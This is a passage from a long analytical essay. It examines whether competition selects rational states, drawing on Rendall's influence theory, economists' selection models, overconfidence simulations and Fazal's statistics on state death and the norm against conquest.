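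This gives Rendall an explanation for conduct that Mearsheimer must treat as folly. Mearsheimer has complained that the United States is addicted to war and has condemned NATO's expansion as a needless provocation of Russia. Rendall replies that a country without such a creed would not have become the leading power, and Mearsheimer would now be complaining about some other country. Expanding NATO made the United States less safe by estranging a state with thousands of nuclear weapons, but it increased American influence. Given Russia's large nuclear deterrent, it was hard to see how NATO could threaten Russia's survival, but it did threaten Russia's influence. Writing in 2022, Rendall judged that the invasion of Ukraine had raised Russia's expected influence in the short term.

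### Competition inside the state

If great powers behave as though they wanted influence, they should bandwagon more often than they do. Balancing makes sense for a state that fears being the next victim, but a state that wants influence would often do better by joining the winning side. Rendall explains why bandwagoning is less common than expected by multilevel selection, which acts both among groups and among the members within each group, sometimes in opposite directions.

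Evolutionary economists describe a version of this problem in firms. A firm gains an advantage if its employees work long hours for low pay and never leave for a rival, but each employee gains by doing none of this. Which sort of employee becomes common depends on whether competition is fiercer between firms or within them. Rendall argues that Waltz overlooked the equivalent tension in states. Waltz was confident that a "hardy political survivor" like Saddam Hussein would never do anything suicidal with nuclear weapons. But if leaders need risky policies to keep their supporters, those who take the risks will be the ones who survive politically.

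Domestic and international selection first conflicted over nationalism and later both favored it. The French Revolution showed that nationalism made armies stronger, but it also threatened the legitimacy of Europe's monarchs, who removed or sidelined the politicians who wanted to use it. Because it ruined careers at home, nationalism stayed rare even though it would have increased a state's influence abroad. By the late nineteenth century, governments had learned to harness national feeling. Nationalism then helped politicians at home as well as states abroad, and in Rendall's account the result was an intense competition for influence that ended in two world wars.

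Democracy, by contrast, favors cautious politicians. Most people value what they have more than what they might gain, and a person is much easier to kill than a state, so voters tend to reward politicians who keep them safe. Voters also bear the burden of war themselves, so a democratic government can usually win support for a war only if the enemy is weak or the war looks necessary for defense. As democracy spreads, cautious politicians win office in more countries, and more states behave as defensive realists say they should.

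Rendall argues that democracies can survive against bolder dictatorships because they are more productive, much as firms that their workers own and manage can survive without maximizing profit. The Soviet Union competed harder than the West during the Cold War, but from a smaller economic base. This explanation is plausible for the Cold War, but it means that the safety of cautious democracies depends on their staying richer than their rivals, which the theory does not guarantee.

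The United States fits the argument less well. Tang and Long (2011) report in *America's military interventionism* that it has intervened militarily overseas far more than other major states since the Second World War, and it was a democracy throughout. Rendall's exception for weak adversaries covers many of these interventions, but with that exception the theory amounts mainly to the claim that democracies avoid wars they might lose badly, which sensible dictators do as well. Rendall also cites research by Mary Caprioli and Peter Trumbore suggesting that so-called rogue states are not especially aggressive, although their rulers face few constraints at home. Rudloff's results raise a doubt about the dates, because they show more support for defensive realism before 1914, when several of the major powers were far from democratic and nationalism was supposedly driving all the major powers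 to compete for influence.

### Measuring fitness before the results are in

Rendall avoids a circular argument by defining fitness as a propensity, but testing the theory requires measuring that propensity before the outcome is known. A zoologist can do this by timing a gazelle before a predator arrives. For states, somebody would have to rate resources, institutions and strategic culture in, say, 1700, and then check whether the ratings predicted who had influence in 1800. Rendall doesn't attempt this. He also allows that different traits can produce fitness in different cases, which is surely true but makes it easy for a historian to choose a trait that fits the outcome afterward.

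Suppose, in the invented example, that a great power has ten times the influence of an ordinary state and that a ruined state has none. A bold state's expected influence is then 1.5 (0.10 × 10 + 0.50 × 1) and a cautious state's is 1.04. If a great power has only four times the influence of an ordinary state, the figures are 0.90 and 0.98, so the cautious states are fitter, but the bold ones still supply just over half of the great powers. The casino analogy therefore explains why we find bold states among the great powers, even if boldness lowers a state's expected influence. Rendall doesn't count the losers or put a number on influence, and he would need to do both to show that boldness is fit in his own sense.

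The casino analogy also describes how states become great powers better than how they remain great powers. If each big gamble carries a 10 percent chance of losing that rank, only about 35 percent of the great powers that take ten such gambles will keep it. Rendall accounts for reversals by separating short-run from long-run effects. Extreme nationalism helped Germany and Japan mobilize in the 1930s, then united their enemies against them. He suggests that offensive and defensive realists may each be right over different spans of time. If so, the verdict on any trait depends on when it is judged, since German nationalism looked very fit at the end of 1940.

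Strategic culture must also last long enough for selection to act on it. Prussia's arguably did, from the eighteenth century to 1945. Sweden's didn't, since the country had been a great power before it withdrew from great-power competition. Germany, in Rendall's own description, now exerts its influence chiefly by non-military means. The United States is the most awkward case for the theory, because Rendall writes that it had the resources of a great power by the end of the nineteenth century but built the matching ideology only during the Second World War. If power usually comes before ideology, great powers hold expansionist beliefs because power gives them the opportunity, and selection has little to do with it. Rendall could answer that the United States had already expanded across a continent, so some of the ideology was there from the start. Historians could help decide between these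 accounts by establishing whether power or ideology came first in a larger number of countries.

### Whether a fit state is a rational one

If Rendall is right that competition favors states that act as if they sought influence, those states have as-if rationality with respect to influence. Whether they are instrumentally rational depends on what they actually want, which the theory leaves open by design. A risky policy may have been a reasonable means for Moltke, who wanted Germany to count for something in the world, but it was a poor means for a conscript who wanted to go home.

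Some realists define a rational state as one that seeks to survive. On that definition, a state that accepts a higher risk of destruction in return for influence is acting irrationally, and if Rendall is right, the competition that was supposed to eliminate such states has been promoting them. Competition can also favor irrational beliefs. In one well-known mathematical model, overconfidence is an advantage whenever the prize is large enough relative to the losses from fighting.

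One could define rationality without requiring states to put security first. Slenzok argues in *What is wrong with Mearsheimer's offensive realism* that Mearsheimer's theory rests on an implausible notion of absolute national security. People sensibly accept some danger for the sake of wealth, liberty or honor, and it would be strange to call a state irrational for doing the same. But this looser definition makes it harder to judge from competition whether a state is rational, because if a state may reasonably trade safety for other things, we cannot tell from its survival or ruin whether it made the trade well.

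Selection does not guarantee coherence either, because selection at different levels can give one state aims that defeat each other. A democracy may inherit alliances, bases and an ideology suited to competing for world leadership, while its voters elect politicians who promise to stay out of the wars that such commitments can lead to. The commitments and the promises are each well adapted to the competition that produced them. But the government may then make threats that its voters will not let it carry out, which is worse for both influence and security than either a bold policy or a modest one.

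## Mathematical models of when competition favors rational actors

Economists have turned parts of the selection argument that Waltz borrowed from them into theorems. These models show which assumptions the argument needs and how much changes when one fails, though they can't show on their own how states behave.

### Success without calculation

In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) began with a problem for the idea that firms maximize profit. A manager who doesn't know the future has to choose among plans that each have a range of possible results. One plan may offer a higher average profit than another but a greater chance of heavy losses, so it makes no sense to ask which is the maximum. Alchian therefore dropped foresight from his model and asked what an economist could still predict.

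Alchian imagined thousands of travelers leaving Chicago, each picking a road at random, with gas stations on only one road. Before long, everyone still moving is on that road, and an observer might call them wise. An economist who knows where the gas is can predict which road they will be on without knowing anything about them. Alchian's more practical example was a rise in wages. Every businessman may truthfully say that he hasn't changed his workforce, but firms that happen to use less labor now have lower costs than the others and are more likely to survive, so the average firm comes to use less labor.

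Alchian argued that competition can only pick the best of what somebody has tried, and that a firm needs only positive profits to survive. He also thought that the more uncertain the world is, the more likely profits are to go to "venturesome and lucky" people instead of careful ones who gather facts. This is a problem for applying his argument to war, which is highly uncertain.

In 1953 Milton Friedman drew a stronger conclusion than Alchian, arguing that natural selection helps to validate the assumption that firms maximize profits (Blume and Easley 2007, *Market Competition and Selection*). Stephen Enke had said something similar in 1951, but only about firms in active competition, where a firm that falls much short of the best cannot earn enough to stay open. Alchian's argument requires a firm to beat only its actual rivals, who may be mediocre, while Friedman's requires competition tight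 enough to drive mediocre firms out of business.

Edith Penrose objected in 1952 that competition is rarely so severe. In a passage that Rendall quotes, she pointed out that nothing about how firms are started ensures a constant supply of more firms than can survive. Animals, by contrast, produce far more offspring than their surroundings can feed, so small differences determine which ones live. If people start only about as many firms as the market can support, mediocre firms can last a long time. Rendall thinks the objection applies even more strongly to states.

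Penrose also complained that the biological analogy left out human motives and decisions. According to Levallois, in *Why were biological analogies in economics “a bad thing”?*, she feared that it made the growth of big business look natural and even inevitable. This objection is less damaging to Alchian, who never denied that managers have purposes. Besides his random travelers, he described managers who imitate successful firms and learn by trial and error. But he doubted that trial and error would lead them to the best policy. A firm may have to accept worse results before it can reach the best ones, just as a nearsighted grasshopper at the top of one rock may have to go down before it can reach the top of the mound. And if conditions keep changing, a firm cannot tell whether better results come from its new policy or from easier times.

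### How fast selection works

A simple calculation quantifies Penrose's objection. Suppose half of the competitors in a system are sensible and half are foolish. Only foolish ones are eliminated, and a newcomer that copies a randomly chosen survivor replaces each one. These assumptions are about as favorable to selection as possible.

Newcomers join each type in proportion to its current numbers, so only eliminations change the ratio of sensible to foolish competitors. This ratio grows as exp(d × t), where t is time in years and d is the foolish type's elimination rate minus the sensible type's.

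If one competitor in 1,000 dies each year at the start, and all the deaths fall on the foolish half, that half's elimination rate is 2 in 1,000, so d is 0.002. Sensible competitors outnumber foolish ones by 9 to 1 when d × t reaches about 2.2, the natural logarithm of 9, which takes about 1,100 years. If one competitor in 10 dies each year at the start, d is 0.2 and the same change takes about 11 years. Historical death rates are closer to 1 in 1,000 for states and 1 in 10 for firms.

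Assuming that half the competitors are sensible at the start is also generous. If only one in 100 is, reaching a 9-to-1 majority takes about 3,400 years at the slower rate and 34 years at the faster one.

The formula describes what happens on average in a large population, but there are few great powers. If there are six, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying in a given year, a death occurs about once in 167 years, and the chance that a century passes without one is about 55 percent. Foolishness also raises the risk of elimination but is not its only cause, so luck can push the system in the wrong direction. Suppose three of the six states are foolish, each of these is twice as likely to die in a given year as a sensible one, and newcomers again copy a random survivor. The foolish type then eventually takes over one time in nine. If foolishness raises the risk by only 20 percent, the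 foolish type takes over 37 percent of the time. In a system of 100 states, half of each type, its chance of taking over with the same 20 percent disadvantage would be about 1 in 9,000.

Chance also makes long survival a poor sign of skill. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins. Each pair plays until the winner of the first toss is no longer ahead. At one toss a second for eight hours a day, about a hundred pairs are still playing after ten years. If the players' heirs continue the game, about a dozen pairs are still playing after a thousand years, purely by luck. To judge whether a state's long survival reflects skill, a historian would need to know how many states started out with it and what risks they faced.

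### What financial markets reward

Selection can work much faster when no one has to die. In a financial market, traders who make mistakes lose wealth to those who don't, and so lose influence over prices. This process resembles Rendall's version of selection among states.

Suppose two traders bet repeatedly on a fair coin. One correctly believes that the chance of heads is 0.5, and the other believes it is 0.6. They start with equal wealth, invest the same share of it each round, and divide the investment between a claim that pays on heads and one that pays on tails, in proportion to their beliefs. Each head multiplies the ratio of the accurate trader's wealth to the other's by 0.5/0.6, or 0.83, and each tail multiplies it by 0.5/0.4, or 1.25. One head and one tail together raise the ratio by about 4 percent.

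The average advantage per round is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.4), or about 0.02. This is the relative entropy, which measures how far a belief diverges from the truth, and it plays the same part here as d did in the calculation about deaths. The accurate trader should be nine times as rich as the other after about 108 rounds, though the other trader still has about a 15 percent chance of being ahead at that point. Playing 108 rounds takes less than four months at one round a day, but would take more than 2,000 years if each round were a major war that came every 20 years.

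Patience matters as well as accuracy, because a trader who saves more has more to invest. Economists measure patience by a discount factor. Someone with a discount factor of 0.95 values a benefit in the next round at 95 percent of the same benefit now. Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, combine patience and accuracy in a survival index:

survival index = ln(discount factor) − relative entropy of the truth with respect to the trader's beliefs

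They prove that if a trader's index is lower than another's, that trader's consumption eventually shrinks toward zero. An accurate trader with a discount factor of 0.95 has an index of about −0.051. A trader with a discount factor of 0.98 who believes the chance of heads is 0.6 has an index of about −0.041. The patient trader with the wrong belief therefore ends up with everything, and the price of a bet on heads settles at 0.6.

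Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, showed that if traders are equally patient and some have correct expectations, only those with correct expectations survive. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended the result to a wide class of economies with complete markets, where traders can buy and sell a claim on every possible event. Attitudes to risk don't affect who survives in these economies. Traders with wrong beliefs lose their wealth because they willingly sell claims they consider worthless. Suppose a coin is fair, but a trader is sure that it comes up heads 60 percent of the time. She thinks it impossible that half of all tosses will be heads in the long run, so she gives up everything she would own in that case for a little more in the cases she believes in. Because half of all tosses do come up heads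 in the long run, she eventually has nothing left.

These theorems are the best support for the selection argument, but they are weaker than they may seem. If nobody's beliefs are correct, the market selects the least mistaken trader, which can make prices less accurate. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* points out that this selection destroys any accuracy the market gained from opposite errors canceling out. For instance, if two equally rich traders put the chance of heads on a fair coin at 0.42 and 0.6, the price of a bet on heads starts at 0.51. The second trader is further from the truth, so if both are equally patient, that trader's share of the wealth shrinks toward zero and the price moves to 0.42.

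The result can also fail when markets are incomplete, meaning that traders cannot bet on everything they disagree about. Blume and Easley describe traders who are irrationally optimistic about an asset and bid up its price. Rational traders see that the asset is now a poor buy, so they save less and consume more. This is the best choice for them, but their share of the wealth shrinks toward zero.

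International politics has nothing like a complete market. If a government knows that its neighbor overrates its own army, it can't simply bet against that belief. It usually has to fight to profit from the error, and fighting damages the winner too. The mistaken belief may also go untested for decades. In the theorems, therefore, false beliefs cause losses every round, whereas a state may suffer for its false beliefs only in the rare years when it goes to war.

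Aiming for the best average result can ruin even someone whose beliefs are correct. Suppose a gambler can bet at even odds on a coin that he rightly believes will land his way 60 percent of the time. Staking everything on every toss maximizes his average wealth, which grows by 20 percent a toss, but leaves him only a 0.6 percent chance of having any money after ten tosses. Under the Kelly rule, which maximizes the average growth rate of wealth, he would stake 20 percent of his wealth each time.

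Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner found a similar problem with firms in 1999. As Blume and Easley explain, a firm that maximizes the expected value of its dividends keeps only a limited reserve, so a long enough run of losses will bankrupt it. The owners may accept this because they have already received the dividends. This is also a problem for Rendall's definition of fitness as expected influence, because a policy of staking everything may have the highest expected influence and still ruin almost every state that follows it for long.

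### When overconfidence pays

In the market models, a false belief is a handicap that patience can at best offset. *The Evolution of Overconfidence* (Johnson and Fowler 2009) models two individuals who want the same resource and finds that a false belief can be an advantage in such a contest.

Two individuals, each with a certain strength, decide whether to claim a resource worth r. If only one claims it, that one gets it without a fight. If both do, they fight, both lose c, and the stronger one wins the resource. Each sees the other's strength with some random error and may also misjudge its own by a fixed amount. Overconfident individuals overrate their own strength, underconfident ones underrate it, and unbiased ones judge it correctly. All of them claim the resource if they think they are stronger. Types that do well then become more common, through reproduction or because others copy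 them.

Johnson and Fowler first assumed that individuals overestimate or underestimate their opponents by a fixed amount, with equal probability. When the prize is worth more than 1.5 times the cost of fighting, only a population made up entirely of overconfident individuals is stable. When it is worth less than a third of the cost, a population of underconfident individuals is stable. Between those values, a mixture of the two is always stable, while a population of unbiased individuals is stable only if the errors are small enough. Johnson and Fowler then drew the errors from a bell curve, which is more realistic. In this version, overconfidence prevails when the prize is worth more than about 0.7 times the cost, underconfidence prevails when it is worth less, and unbiased judgment is stable only at exactly that ratio. The greater the uncertainty about opponents, the larger the bias that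 does best.

Overconfidence can benefit a state in this model because a stronger rival sometimes misjudges the situation and doesn't claim the prize. Suppose the prize is worth 3 and a state loses 1 by fighting. A state that is sure to lose any fight gains 3 if its rival doesn't claim the prize and loses 1 if it does. Claiming the prize therefore benefits the weaker state on average if the rival stays out more than a quarter of the time. An overconfident state makes such claims because it thinks it would win. The benefit doesn't come from bluffing, because Johnson and Fowler assume that a state's overconfidence doesn't make it look stronger to its rival.

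But a state with accurate beliefs could do this arithmetic too, and claim the prize while knowing that it is the weaker side. Unbiased individuals in the model can't, because under its rule they claim the prize only if they think they are stronger. The model therefore shows that overconfidence beats accurate judgment combined with an overly cautious rule, but it doesn't show whether overconfidence would beat accurate judgment combined with good strategy. Johnson and Fowler observe that the biased individuals act as if they had calculated the expected result of a risky choice, so competition in their model produces as-if rationality through false beliefs. A real government would have trouble confining such beliefs to the one decision they improve. If it overrates its army enough to claim a province, it might also send too few troops.

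Because of the threshold, the model favors underconfidence when a war would harm states far more than the prize is worth, as when nuclear powers quarrel over a border district. Johnson and Fowler suggest that people may have kept a bias toward overconfidence that helped them in the past, when conflict did less harm relative to its rewards.

### Simulated systems of states

A model of a contest between two individuals leaves out third parties, geography and the advantages of size. *Fortune Favours the Bold* (Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman 2011) adds these in a computer simulation that divides a 30-by-30 grid of provinces among 50 states. Each state draws resources from its provinces. When judging its own strength, it multiplies those resources by its "confidence factor", so a state with a factor of 2 thinks it is twice as strong as it is. It judges its neighbors' strength correctly. In each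 round, a state attacks the neighbor it thinks it has the best chance of beating, provided it puts that chance above 50 percent. The states' actual resources determine the odds, and the winner takes a province from the loser. If the loss of a capital breaks up a state, the new states inherit its confidence factor.

Johnson and colleagues found that overconfident states came to predominate in their model, even though the extra wars that overconfidence led them to start were all against stronger opponents. The result held across changes to the grid size, the number of states and other settings. In one typical run, the prevailing type overestimated its resources about fourfold. States with extremely high confidence did badly, however.

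Johnson and colleagues compare the main cause of overconfident states' success to a lottery. These states fight more often, so although many of them perish, a few win several wars in a row and grow large enough to win most of the later ones. They are also more likely to join in when another state attacks a weak neighbor, which then has to divide its defenses. Rendall's bold states reach the top in much the same way, and here too the typical bold state does not share in that success.

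The rule for attacking matters as much here as in the two-player model. When Johnson and colleagues let states attack only at better than even odds, overconfidence did even better, because unbiased states passed up wars they would probably have won. When they let states attack at worse than even odds, underconfidence did better. The most successful bias offset a rule that made states attack too rarely or too often.

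The simulation has no defensive alliances, on which Waltz's theory depends. Johnson and colleagues expect that adding them would help weak states and reduce the advantage of overconfidence. An earlier simulation gives some reason to doubt this. In *Emergent Actors in World Politics* (1997), Cederman filled a 20-by-20 grid with small states, some of them predators and the rest content with what they had. Predators attacked neighbors when they had a large enough advantage in resources. According to Lazer's review of the book, defensive alliances and conditions that favored defenders made it more likely that one state would conquer the rest. Both slowed the growth of all the predators, so when one became large, it had no rival of similar size to stop it.

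Lazer calls this a strong criticism of Waltz but notes that Waltz was writing about a world that already had several great powers, whereas Cederman's model begins with hundreds of tiny states. The grid also has no mountains or national loyalties to stop an empire from growing. Lazer also worries that small, apparently harmless modeling choices might affect the results of such simulations. For example, Cederman's large states add up the varying output of many provinces, so their resources are steadier than those of small states. This makes a standoff between two large predators more stable than one between two small ones.

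Most runs of the overconfidence simulation also ended with one state controlling the whole grid, though no state has ever controlled all of modern Europe. The model is missing something that kept Europe divided, and that may also have limited the rewards of overconfidence. One possible factor is secession, since a simulated conqueror never loses territory to rebels and so keeps what it wins by luck far more securely than Napoleon did.

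## The statistical record of state death

Realists treated survival as the main goal of states, but for a long time hardly anyone compiled a list of the states that had died. In *State Death in the International System*, Fazal (2004) set out to study systematically how often states die and why.

Tanisha Fazal defines state death as a state's formal loss of control over its foreign policy to another state. By this definition, a state survives if it loses a province or its government falls in a coup. It dies if a conqueror annexes it or takes over its foreign affairs during an occupation, or if it voluntarily gives up its independence to join a larger state.

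Fazal took her list of states from the Correlates of War project, which collects statistics on wars. For the years before 1920, the project counts a state only if it had at least half a million people and hosted diplomatic missions from both Britain and France. Of the 202 states in her data, 50 died between 1816 and 1992, 35 of them violently.

Paraguay, which lost its independence in 1870, comes close to the kind of case that selection requires. Its ruler, Francisco Solano López, went to war with Brazil and then with Argentina, both far larger than Paraguay. Korea, which lay between Japan, China and Russia, did nothing comparable, but Japan annexed it in 1910 after fighting wars with the other two.

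### What predicts death

Counting the deaths among each kind of state would be misleading, because states joined the list at different times. Suppose 10 of 100 old states die over a century, and 5 of 100 new states die within a decade. More of the old states have died, but the new ones are dying about five times as fast. Fazal therefore used event-history analysis, a method that medical researchers use to study how long patients live. It estimates the hazard, which is the chance that a surviving state will die in the coming year, and how that chance varies with the state's circumstances.

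She found that buffer states, which lie between two rivals, are significantly more likely to die than other states. In her explanation, a buffer state can die without doing anything wrong, because each rival fears that the other will seize it and neither can credibly promise to stay out.

A hypothetical example shows how this can destroy a buffer state that both rivals would rather leave alone. Each rival values an independent buffer at 3, having the buffer to itself at 2, dividing it at 1, and seeing the other take all of it at 0. A rival that expects the other to stay out should stay out too. But if it thinks the other is more likely than not to move in, it does better by moving in. Two sensible governments can therefore destroy a third state because they don't trust each other.

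Austria, Prussia and Russia divided Poland among themselves between 1772 and 1795. Poland did much of what a state should do to survive, according to Waltz's theory. It allied with Prussia in 1790 and adopted a constitution in 1791 that strengthened its government. But Prussia joined Russia in the partition of 1793, and the three powers took the rest of Poland in 1795.

*When States Die* (Valeriano and Van Benthuysen 2012) finds that states involved in territorial disputes are also more likely to die. This result leaves more room for foreign policy to affect survival, because a government can't choose its neighbors but can often decide whether to press a claim.

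Fazal's other two findings are that violent state death virtually ceased after 1945 and that power has only a tenuous relationship with survival. The weak effect of power counts against the view that the international system removes weak states. It is weaker evidence about whether the system removes foolish ones, because data of this kind measure power by such things as population, industry and armed forces. They don't rate governments' judgment, and a state can be prudent or reckless whatever its resources.

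### How many deaths, and how many lasted

Fazal's later figures look different. According to the publisher's summary of her 2007 book, *State Death*, half of the countries on the 1816 map no longer exist. Fazal (2022) writes in *The Return of Conquest?* that from 1816 to 1945 a state disappeared every three years on average, and that about a quarter of all states died violently in that period.

The figures differ mostly because the half is a share of only the states that existed in 1816, including several German and Italian states that vanished when Germany and Italy unified, while the quarter is a share of a larger group that includes states founded later. But the article's numbers give 17 percent for violent deaths (35 of 202) and reach a quarter only if peaceful deaths are included. Fazal revised the Correlates of War list for the book, which probably explains the rest of the difference.

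The counts of restored states are harder to reconcile. The political scientist J. C. Sharman, who uses these figures to argue that elimination is too rare to have shaped states, counts only 15 of the 50 deaths as permanent. Fazal writes that about half of the states that died violently came back. If that holds for the 35 violent deaths in her article, 17 or 18 of them were permanent, which is more than Sharman's total. If none of the 15 states that died peacefully came back, the total rises to about 33. Some of the gap may come from borderline cases, where people can disagree about whether a later state is the same one that died.

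These figures give a rough annual death rate for states. Fazal notes that before 1945 there were about a third as many states as now, or about 65. With one death every three years, each state had about a 1 in 200 chance of dying in a given year. The chance falls to somewhere between 1 in 400 and 1 in 1,000 if we count only permanent deaths and include the safer decades up to 1992, assuming an average of about 130 states after 1945.

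Even at a death rate of 1 in 200, selection is slow. In the earlier model, where sensible and foolish states start out equal in number and only foolish ones die, sensible states would need about 220 years to reach a 9-to-1 majority. If sensible states also died, but half as often as foolish ones, it would take about 660 years. The pre-1945 rate lasted for only 130 years of Fazal's data.

Sharman is right to separate permanent deaths from temporary ones, but a temporary death can still remove a trait. Belgium came back after the German occupation of 1940 to 1944 with much the same constitution and parties, but Germany and Japan, which lost control of their foreign policies in 1945, regained it with new constitutions and far less interest in conquest. A count of permanent deaths would leave out Germany and Japan, the two most important eliminations of the twentieth century if what matters is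 which strategic cultures survive.

### Recognition and survival without defenses

The Correlates of War list also leaves out most of the states that died in the nineteenth century. Butcher (2025) explains that the standard registers treat much of Africa, Asia and the Middle East as blank, although South Asia, West Africa and Southeast Asia were full of states. With those states included, there were more states in 1825 than today, and European colonialism brought mass state death. Some of the states that died had existed only briefly. *Before Colonization*, an Asian Review of Books review of Butcher's book with Ryan Griffiths, mentions Dagestan (1834–1859) and Herat (1829–1863).

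Strang's *Anomaly and commonplace in European political expansion* (1991) had shown why this omission matters. His data run from 1415 to 1987 and include political communities that Western states didn't recognize as sovereign. Recognized states rarely lost their sovereignty, while 263 unrecognized communities became colonies or protectorates. He argued, as Wendt later did, that mutual recognition protects states, and he thought the balance of power could not easily explain the difference.

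Recognition may not fully explain why recognized states survived more often, because colonial powers could withhold it from places they already meant to take. Fazal gives the example of Britain, which signed treaties with Sindh, Nagpur and Punjab but never set up diplomatic missions there, and describes this slight as often "a prelude to invasion". Recognized states may also have had better armies or been farther from the invaders. Still, given Strang's figures, it is hard to argue that elimination has always been rare. It was common among unrecognized states and seems to have depended largely on legal standing, so a British embassy might have protected a ruler in 1850 better than more guns would have.

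*Membership Has Its Privileges* (Fazal and Griffiths 2014), which draws partly on work by David Lake and Angela O'Mahony on the size of states, describes how conquest and unification produced fewer and larger states until the early twentieth century, when the trend reversed. There were 64 states in 1945 and nearly 200 in 2014. Fazal and Griffiths also counted movements trying to found new states, which averaged fewer than 9 a year before 1945 and 51 a year afterward. They argue that a small country no longer needs a large army or a large home market to make independence worthwhile.

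Sharman did fieldwork in three of the smallest states, Nauru, the Seychelles, and St Kitts and Nevis, none of which could hold off a serious attack. Nauru has about 12,000 people and has always been about as hard to defend as it is now. Germany annexed it in 1888, Australia seized it in 1914 and Japan occupied it in 1942, but no state has tried to take it since it became independent in 1968. Its government lost most of its phosphate fortune in bad investments, but Nauru kept its seat at the United Nations.

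Such countries show that a state can now survive without military strength or especially good government. They are weaker evidence about the nineteenth century, when nobody would have granted most of them independence, and about great powers, which have rivals and commitments that Nauru doesn't.

### Whether a norm explains the decline

Fazal attributes the change after 1945 to a norm against conquest. Political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink define a norm as "a standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity". Woodrow Wilson promoted respect for territorial integrity at the end of the First World War, and states then wrote it into the League of Nations Covenant and the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928. After 1945 the United States helped write the norm into the United Nations Charter and, as the strongest power, had reason to enforce it. Fazal grants that nuclear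 weapons, the standoff between the superpowers and cheaper trade also made conquest less attractive.

The norm protects borders more than governments, so a modern invader may remove a government it dislikes but leave the country in place. The Soviet Union invaded Hungary in 1956 and installed a friendlier regime but took no Hungarian land. Violent state death hasn't disappeared. By Fazal's definition, Afghanistan and Iraq died violently after the American invasions of 2001 and 2003, although their borders didn't change.

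Goettlich (2025), in *Territorial Integrity As an Etiquette of Thieves*, disputes when the norm began, arguing that nineteenth-century European law already limited conquest. This argument fits Strang's data, in which recognized states were fairly safe long before the United Nations existed.

In *How States Die*, Lemke tests the norm against conquest on a wider set of competitors that includes territorial contenders, which control territory as states do but lack recognition. Somaliland is an example. A norm among sovereign states should protect those states, so contenders make a useful comparison group. The book's chapter *The Norm Against Conquest and the Survival of States* (2025) reports that death became less likely after 1945 only for the contenders, nearly the opposite of what the norm should produce. Lemke attributes this result to his sample, which covers only the developing world.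 Without the developed world, the earlier finding that the norm protects recognized states no longer appears.

If this is right, the famous drop in state death is due largely to Europe, where Germany and the Soviet Union destroyed several states between 1938 and 1940 and where two nuclear-armed alliances later faced each other. Peace among rich countries has many possible causes besides a norm. But Lemke also defines state death more broadly, counting Somalia as having died in 1991, when its government collapsed, even though no other state took over its foreign policy. A norm against conquest can't prevent internal collapse, so counting collapses would make the norm look weaker than it is.

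Altman (2020), in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, raises a different doubt, using new data on attempts to take territory. After 1945, attempts to conquer whole states became rare, but attempts to conquer parts of states remained far more common than earlier researchers had thought. Before 1945, attackers often started a war and then occupied a large area. Now they more often seize a small area and try to avoid a war, a move known as a fait accompli. They increasingly choose places with few inhabitants and no garrison. Because these small seizures have not declined, Altman thinks the real constraint is on aggression likely to cause a war. He regards the change in conquest as a result of war's decline, not its cause.

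Altman's findings bear on whether states are rational even if he is wrong about the norm. Attackers appear to have changed their methods as the losses from war grew, and this required hardly any state deaths. That suggests they were calculating, or at least learning which gambles turn out badly. It is weaker evidence that their gambles were wise. Argentina, for example, seized the Falkland Islands in 1982 to present Britain with a fait accompli, and was defeated.

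### Whether conquest is returning

When Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, Fazal told E-International Relations that she did not necessarily expect the norm to last forever. She guessed that the West would have responded much more strongly if Russia had tried to take all of Ukraine. After the 2022 invasion, Western governments did impose far heavier sanctions and supply large quantities of weapons, but they did not send armies to expel the invader, as a coalition had done in Kuwait in 1991.

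That spring, Fazal argued that the norm's future depended on other states' response as well as on Russia's success. A limited theft of territory that other states accepted might weaken the norm more than an attempt to take a whole country that they firmly rejected. Her *Conquest Is Back* (2025) is more pessimistic. It describes the norm as crumbling and warns that other powers may be tempted to seize territory if Russia keeps pieces of Ukraine, especially with international recognition. In *Might Unmakes Right*, Hathaway and Shapiro (2025) worry more about the United States, because Donald Trump has threatened to take territory by force, challenging a rule that his country had long upheld.

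In *Holding the World Together?*, Schultz (2025) found that 80 percent of pairs of neighboring states have never had a territorial dispute or settled their last one at least twenty years ago. Only 7 percent, or 24 pairs, have an active dispute in which either side has used or threatened force in the past two decades. New disputes become very rare once two neighbors have gone twenty years without one. Schultz thinks existing disputes could well escalate but considers a general reopening of settled borders the least likely danger. In the book *Taking Territory*, which Dartmouth's Dickey Center (2026) announced in May, Altman likewise argues that large conquests have become less common while small seizures persist.

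Others doubt that the norm against conquest was ever strong. *The Price of Peace in Ukraine*, an article written four years into the war and posted on the University of Maryland's website, argues for accepting a new border. It argues that international order doesn't depend on consistently enforcing a rule against conquest, because states have often redrawn borders by force since 1945.

The difference between losing territory and dying matters a great deal for selection. If Russia keeps the east of Ukraine and Ukraine remains independent, the norm against conquest weakens but the elimination rate doesn't change. Conquest in the form Altman describes could become considerably more common without eliminating any more states than it does now.

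### What a low death rate can hide

States may survive because the threat of death makes them careful, just as most people survive crossing a busy road only because they look first. The rarity of state death is therefore not enough to support Sharman's inference that selection is weak.

The same rate of state death can occur whether or not states' responses to threats affect their survival. Two hypothetical systems each have 100 states and lose one over ten years, so both have an elimination rate of 1 in 1,000 states a year. In the first system, 20 states face a serious threat. Nineteen of them arm or find allies and survive, and the one that does nothing dies. In the second, only one state faces a serious threat, and it dies even though it arms as well as it can.

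To tell these apart, a researcher would need a list of the states that faced serious threats, including threats that came to nothing, and a record of how each state responded. Fazal's buffer variable is a start, because it identifies states in dangerous locations. A researcher could then compare buffer states that armed or found allies early with those that didn't. Poland shows that even states that took these steps early can fail.

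Measures of power alone can't show whether arming helps states survive, because states in danger tend to arm more. Arming could lower their risk and still leave them more likely to die than states that face less danger, so the weak link between power and survival may hide a real benefit. This objection has less force for Nauru, which faces no visible threat and has made no military preparations that could explain the absence of one.

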